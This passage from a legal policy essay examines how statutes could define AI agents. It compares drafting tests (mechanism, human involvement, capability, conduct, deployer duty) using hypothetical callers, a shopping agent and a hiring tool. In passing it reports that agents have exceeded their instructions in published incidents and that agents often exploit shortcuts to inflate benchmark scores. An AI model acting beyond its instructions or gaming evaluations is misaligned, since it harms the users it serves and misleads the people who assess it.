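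CAIDP wrote in the summer of 2026 that SB 1106 would be the first U.S. state or federal law to define agentic AI. Forkast's *What is agent compliance* (2026) reports that no country has enacted a comprehensive statute on AI agents, which does not rule out a definition in a narrower law. The UETA's 1999 definition of an "electronic agent", already law in almost every American state, covers many generative agents.

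### How the new words could age

"Infer", "generative", "stochastic" and "non-predetermined" all describe how a system arrives at its output. Each could become outdated in a different way:

| Word | Distinction it draws | How a firm could fall outside it | How it could age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer | Learned or reasoned methods, as opposed to rules that people wrote | Write the rules by hand | Could spread to ordinary software that AI tools write |
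| Generative | Systems that create content resembling their training data | Use a system that selects or acts without creating content | Could miss agents trained mainly by trial and error |
| Stochastic | Systems whose output depends partly on chance | Turn off sampling | Could miss deterministic agents |
| Non-predetermined | Replies that do not exist in advance | Generate and store the replies beforehand | Could miss systems with very large stores of replies |

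"Stochastic" is the weakest of the four terms. A single setting can change whether a system is stochastic, and whether chance played a part has almost no bearing on whether a purchase or an email was harmful. If developers made agents more predictable, as many customers would like, their products could fall outside the definition even as they became more capable.

The term "generative" may not clearly cover agents, because California's existing definition ties it to synthetic content that "emulates the structure and characteristics" of the training data. An agent that operates a computer mostly produces clicks and commands. It may also have learned through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. A firm could argue that a sequence of clicks is not synthetic content, or that the agent learned it from experience and is not emulating anything.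 A court might reject both arguments if the agent contains a language model, but they would be stronger for a later design without one.

The word "infer" has the opposite problem. As AI tools write more software, a definition meant to exclude conventional programs could start to include those written by AI. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined "solely by natural persons", and the Commission says that inference during the building phase counts. Suppose a shop asks an AI coding tool for a program that reorders stock when ten boxes are left. The program follows one fixed rule and contains no model, but a person did not write all of it. The shop could argue that an employee chose the rule and the tool only turned it into code. That argument is less convincing if the employee asked only for "a sensible reordering system" and the tool chose the number ten.

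Despite the weaknesses of such words, drafters who removed them would still need a way to distinguish AI from ordinary software. Kazakhstan's 2025 law, as Legal 500 describes it, defines AI as the ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results comparable or superior to a person's. That definition doesn't depend on any particular technique, but it could also cover a pocket calculator, which does long division faster and more accurately than nearly anyone. The lists of exempt products that American states use become harder to apply as the products change. An exemption for spreadsheets was clear when they only added up columns, but it is less clear when a spreadsheet contains an agent that can read the figures, decide which customers are late and email them. To exclude that agent from the exemption, a drafter has to say what makes it different from the rest of the program.

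## How the main drafting options classify the same systems

A drafter who wants to cover harmful automation can name a mechanism, add a condition that no human is involved, describe a capability, prohibit certain conduct or effects, or put a duty on the deployer regardless of the tool it uses. This section compares these options using six hypothetical systems. Four of them call people who have not consented: a predictive dialer with human staff, a soundboard, an AI caller using a list, and an AI caller that picks its own targets. The fifth is an AI shopping agent that orders ten lamps for a user who wanted one. The sixth is a scoring tool that ranks job applicants. A manager approves its ranking in two minutes, and the firm gives rejected applicants no explanation.

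Two more systems harm nobody. A scripted phone menu answers customers who call the insulation firm, and a fixed purchasing script reorders insulation when ten rolls are left.

The results depend on the exact wording, so the table tests a simplified version of each option:

- Mechanism: the system dials numbers from a number generator or plays recorded speech.
- No human: no person takes a meaningful part in the conversation, order or decision.
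- Capability: the system infers from its input how to generate outputs.
- Conduct or effect: someone calls people without consent, places an order the buyer did not ask for, or rejects job applicants without explanation.
- Deployer's duty: anyone who arranges calls, purchases or hiring decisions must take reasonable care to prevent harm, whatever tool they use.

| System | Mechanism | No human | Capability | Conduct or effect | Deployer's duty |
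|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive dialer with human staff | No | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Soundboard | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scripted phone menu (harmless) | Yes | Yes | No, unless it recognises speech | No | Yes |
| AI caller using a list | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI caller that picks its targets | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed purchasing script (harmless) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
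| AI shopping agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring tool with a nominal reviewer | No | Probably | Yes, if it learned from data | Yes | Yes |

The mechanism test covers one of the six harmful systems and the harmless phone menu. The no-human condition probably covers four harmful systems, but also both harmless ones. It would also cover the predictive dialer and the soundboard if the drafter had specified dialling as the step that must involve no human. The capability test covers the same four harmful systems and can exclude the harmless ones, but it misses older equipment that annoys people just as much.

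The conduct test classifies every case correctly, partly because its three prohibitions describe the harms in these cases. If an agent opened a bank account in someone's name without permission, nobody would have violated any of the three.

The duty on deployers covers all eight systems, although reasonable care with a phone menu requires very little. A "yes" in that column means less than in the others, because a deployer that took reasonable care has not broken the duty, even if its agent bought ten lamps.

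### Evasion and fair notice

A firm can usually avoid a mechanism test by changing a component. smb.london's *Hello, is it generative voice AI you're looking for* concludes that AI sales callers may well fall outside the British restriction on "recorded matter", even if their speech software uses a stock of recorded sounds.

*What are live direct marketing calls*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, describes a live call as one where a live person is speaking, and an automated call as one where a dialling system plays a recorded message. The insulation firm's AI caller seems to be neither, so the guidance does not make the firm's position much clearer.

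If a law applies only when no human takes part, a firm can avoid it by adding a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that selects and takes actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action". If a law used that definition, the insulation firm could avoid it by paying someone to click "approve" for each call. A test based on whether the system can infer is harder to avoid, because a firm that gave up inference would lose the conversational ability it bought the system for.

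Conduct tests can be hard to escape by changing tools. For example, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 forbids "any person" to circumvent the technical measures a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits. The FTC sued a group of resellers in August 2025, alleging that they had obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts and bought over 107,000 tickets in fourteen months. The resellers replied that the Act did not apply because they used no bots.

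In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the case against resellers who argued that they had not used bots. The Act's operative text does not mention bots, and the judge reasoned that people working together could cause the same harm. The judge also rejected the argument that the Act was too vague for people who don't use bots to understand. The FTC still has to prove its allegations.

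The same wording would treat a purchasing script and an AI shopping agent alike. Evading a purchase limit with either one might break the law, but buying two tickets for its user would not.

Conduct tests still leave room for argument. The FTC alleges that the resellers used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit. That averages about 5.6 tickets per account, which is below the limit, so the allegation depends heavily on treating the accounts as one buyer. The resellers also say Ticketmaster encouraged their behaviour, and the judge deferred ruling on that argument.

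A duty of reasonable care gives firms the least precise notice of what they must do. The insulation firm might not know whether it has to test its agent on a hundred calls or ten thousand, but it could not safely use the agent's unpredictability as an excuse. Blycha and colleagues point out that negligence law generally requires a firm to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen, and that agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents. They also cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

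Strict liability would make a deployer pay even if it was careful, so there would be no argument about whether it took reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability as an open question and warn that firms might avoid agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

Duties on deployers do little when the deployer is overseas or has disappeared. The Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, a bill in Congress, would require telephone providers to post a bond. The Congressional Research Service says the bond might push providers and their insurers to prevent scam traffic more rigorously.

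### Who can prove the facts

A conduct test relies mostly on facts known to the person who receives the call, such as the time, the caller's number, what the voice said and whether she asked it to stop. She cannot tell where the caller got her number, which software produced the voice, or whether a supervisor was listening. She can also say that she never consented, and the firm can answer by producing a form she signed.

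The evidence for a mechanism or capability test is in the equipment of the firm or its supplier, while the evidence for a no-human condition is in staffing records that the firm may not have kept.

Even the company that supplies an agent's model may not know whether a person took part. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined nearly a million tool calls (the requests through which an agent uses other software) and estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. But Anthropic could not see whether its customers reviewed the results afterwards, or whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. A regulator with all of Anthropic's logs might therefore still be unable to decide whether a no-human condition applied.

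Under a duty of care, the person harmed can usually prove the harm, but only the deployer knows what precautions it took. This option therefore works much better if the law also requires the deployer to keep records.

### Schuett's criteria for legal definitions

Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* offers six criteria for legal definitions. A definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It should be precise, so that a case clearly falls inside or outside it, and understandable, so that in principle a non-expert could apply it. It should be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with little effort and with information they typically have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

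Schuett links the criterion that a definition should not be over-inclusive to the EU principle of proportionality. The criteria of precision and understandability come from the EU principle of legal certainty and the American doctrine against vague laws, which the ticket resellers invoked. Schuett treats practicability and flexibility as good legislative practice, not as requirements of higher law.

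Existing definitions of AI do badly on this list. Schuett finds them highly over-inclusive, because they cover harmless game-playing programs, and vague, because they often depend on disputed ideas such as intelligence. Some are also under-inclusive. A definition that covers only systems that achieve their goals would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, even though regulators should presumably worry most about such a car. The definitions are flexible, but Schuett thinks that is not enough to justify using "AI" to set a law's scope.

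Schuett would start with the risk that lawmakers want to reduce and then name its main causes. These can be technical approaches (how a system is made), applications (what people use it for) or capabilities (what it can do). For example, a virtual assistant that reminds its user of birthdays creates much less risk than one that can buy products, so a consumer law might cover only assistants that can make purchases.

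Schuett also suggests combining causes. A law could, for example, cover facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and trained on labelled examples (supervised learning). A similar rule for telephone calls might cover systems that make sales calls and can hold a conversation. It would include both AI callers in the table and exclude the phone menu, but it would also miss the predictive dialer and the soundboard. Each added element also creates another way to avoid the rule. A police force, for example, could buy a facial recognition system trained by a different method.

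Whether a definition is practicable depends on who has to apply it. Schuett rates definitions by technical approach as practicable because information about the approach is "easy to obtain", which is too optimistic about proof. It may be easy for the developer to obtain, but people suing over autodialers have struggled for years to find out whether a system used a number generator, and a deployer that rents its model may not know the relevant setting. A law that private plaintiffs enforce should therefore use facts that they can find.

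### Grading agents by autonomy

Some researchers would rate systems on a scale of autonomy instead of asking whether each one is an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels based on the user's role, which is operator at Level 1, then collaborator, consultant, approver and, at Level 5, observer. At Level 4, the agent contacts the user only when it needs something from her, such as a password or approval for an important action. At Level 5, she can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

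The paper also proposes autonomy certificates. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, which would test it and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. Adding a tool or moving the agent to a new setting could invalidate the certificate. Certificates would suit agents better than a single permanent label, though a firm that changed its agent every week would need frequent renewals.

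*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with where it acts. An agent with limited powers over physical objects can therefore get the same efficacy grade as one with greater powers that acts only through human intermediaries. Goal complexity rises with the number of parts an agent must divide a goal into and balance. A regulator could use these grades to impose light duties on an agent that drafts emails and heavier ones on an agent that runs a power station.

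As with Singapore's framework, a statute that used these grades would still need a threshold. If duties started at Level 5, a developer could avoid them by adding an approval button. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts that an agent that earns money on its own can carry similar risks to one that needs only a simple approval to do so. Osmond and Jego add that a rule starting at Level 4 or 5 creates a safe harbour for Level 3 agents, which already plan and carry out several steps with tools. Their Level 3 differs from Level 3 on the scale based on users' roles, so a statute that borrowed only the number would be ambiguous.

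Measuring an agent's level of autonomy is harder still. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys the available tests and reports that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores. Benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent can complete a task, not how much freedom its user gives it. A legal threshold would also make developers want their agents to score low rather than high.

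*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) instead rates agents by inspecting their code, which avoids the cost and risk of running them. But *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that code does not capture how an agent and its user interact, and proposes finding the least human help an agent needs to reach a set pass mark.

Suppose the pass mark is 90 successful bookings out of 100. The insulation firm's agent makes 82 successful bookings alone and 93 when a person can approve or reject its proposals, so it gets Level 4. With a pass mark of 80, the same agent would get Level 5. The method could also give an incompetent agent a lower autonomy grade than a competent one even if the firm lets both call people unsupervised, whereas a law about harm should grade the incompetent agent higher.

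The same product can also have different levels of autonomy with different users. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They still seemed to be watching, so a law that counted only approvals would underestimate their involvement.

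The other grades also have gaps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide agents' environments into simulated ones, ones where people must carry out the agent's suggestions, and physical ones with tangible objects. A shopping agent that pays from a bank account fits none of these well, since the payment is real but involves neither a human intermediary nor a physical object. They offer the scheme as a rough guide, which is a sensible use for it, but a statute with penalties would need to close that gap.

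### Presumptions, lists, review dates and exemptions

Lawmakers can make up for an imperfect definition with other provisions, such as a rebuttable presumption, which has a court assume one fact when someone proves another, unless the other side shows that the assumption is wrong. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The operation count is a crude measure of capability, but a developer can calculate it before training begins.

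Presumptions can also help when the defendant holds the evidence. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, someone who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can still rebut the presumption. A calling law could similarly presume that a firm used an autodialer if the firm refused to produce its logs. This would have helped many of the plaintiffs who could describe their calls but not the equipment.

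If an agency can update a list, the legislature may not have to rewrite a definition. The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that most of the Act's main duties apply only to systems classified as high-risk. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within areas the legislature chose, such as employment and law enforcement, and only if they are at least as risky as uses already listed. The European Parliament or the Council can block an addition. Ordinary shopping is not one of the areas, so the Commission could not add every shopping agent by itself.

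The TCPA mostly gives the FCC power to exempt calls from its restrictions. The agency can exempt noncommercial calls to home lines from the restriction on artificial or prerecorded voices, and it can exempt calls to mobile phones if they cost the recipient nothing. Each exemption must specify who may call, whom they may call and how often. But nothing in the statute expressly lets the FCC add equipment to the definition of an autodialer. Congress could grant that power, but it would have to give the agency a principle to follow, and courts would still check that each addition stayed within it. Without such a grant, a trial judge may reject the agency's interpretation of the statute, as *McLaughlin* confirmed.

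The EU AI Act, as adopted, requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need amending, but the legislature does not have to act on the Commission's conclusions. A sunset clause puts more pressure on lawmakers than a review requirement does, because the rule expires unless they renew it. If a sunset clause applied to protections against telemarketing calls, telemarketers would have a reason to obstruct renewal, so it would be safer to let exemptions expire instead.

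Exemptions for ordinary devices help when a broad definition would otherwise cover too much. The federal Wiretap Act's definition of an intercepting device excludes hearing aids that correct a person's hearing to no better than normal. This condition stops an eavesdropper from calling a powerful microphone a hearing aid. A calling law that exempted all smartphones would let a firm run its campaign from a large number of them. An exemption for personal calls would protect the phone owner without creating that loophole.

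### Two illustrations of a new calling rule

The 1991 rule could drop its definition of the machine or replace it. The two drafts below are illustrations, and no legislature is considering either.

**Illustration A: conduct**

> No person may make or arrange more than 100 calls or texts in a day to people who have not consented. No person may call or text anyone who has asked that person to stop. These rules apply however the caller chooses the numbers or produces the words. Emergency messages are exempt. A caller who reasonably believed that the recipient had consented is not liable for messages sent before the recipient objected.

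**Illustration B: automation, with repairs**

> No person may use automated means to call or text anyone who has not consented. A call or text uses automated means if no person individually selected the recipient, or if the recipient hears a voice when no person is speaking. A court must presume automated means if the caller contacted more than 100 people that day, unless the caller's records show otherwise. Personal and emergency messages are exempt. The FCC may by rule add other methods of contacting people on a similar scale. It may also exempt methods that cause little nuisance, but each exemption expires after five years.

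Neither draft covers the purchasing script, the shopping agent or the scoring tool, because none of them calls anyone. The table compares how the drafts treat the five telephone systems and some harder cases, assuming that each of the four outbound systems calls 1,000 people a day without consent.

| Case | Illustration A | Illustration B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive dialer with human staff | Covered | Covered |
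| Soundboard | Covered | Covered |
| Scripted phone menu answering customers | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI caller using a list | Covered | Covered |
| AI caller that picks its targets | Covered | Covered |
| Employee clicking "send" on 1,000 texts to strangers | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Fifty campaign volunteers, each dialling 40 strangers by hand | Covered | Not covered if records show it |
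| One scam call using typed words and a cloned voice | Not covered | Covered |
| Party invitation texted to 30 friends | Not covered | Not covered |

Both drafts would have covered the text Marina Soliman received from Subway after replying "STOP". Under Illustration A, Facebook would probably not have been liable for its first alerts to Noah Duguid, because it could reasonably have thought his number belonged to a user. It would have been liable for the alerts it sent after he told it to stop.

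Illustration A is easier for a firm to follow because the firm only has to count its calls and check for consent. The person called cannot count the firm's calls, but telephone companies keep records that do not depend on the firm's honesty. The limit would still let a firm call 100 strangers every day, or 36,500 a year.

Illustration A's more serious drawback is that it would restrict political calls that volunteers dial and speak themselves, if their campaign is large enough to exceed the limit. The TCPA does not restrict these calls, although its do-not-call provisions cover hand-dialled sales calls. Exempting hand-dialled calls would remove this drawback but revive the dispute over which acts count as human intervention.

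Illustration B already has that problem. A firm could rebut the presumption by paying people to click on each recipient and keeping careful records of the clicks. The FCC could add click-to-send platforms by rule, but firms would probably challenge the rule and keep clicking during the case. The draft also leaves unclear whether a person counts as speaking when software disguises her voice during the call.

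Its main advantage is that it covers the single call in a cloned voice, which Illustration A misses because one call is far below the limit. A legislature that preferred Illustration A could add a separate ban on impersonating someone to obtain money, regardless of how the caller produces the voice.
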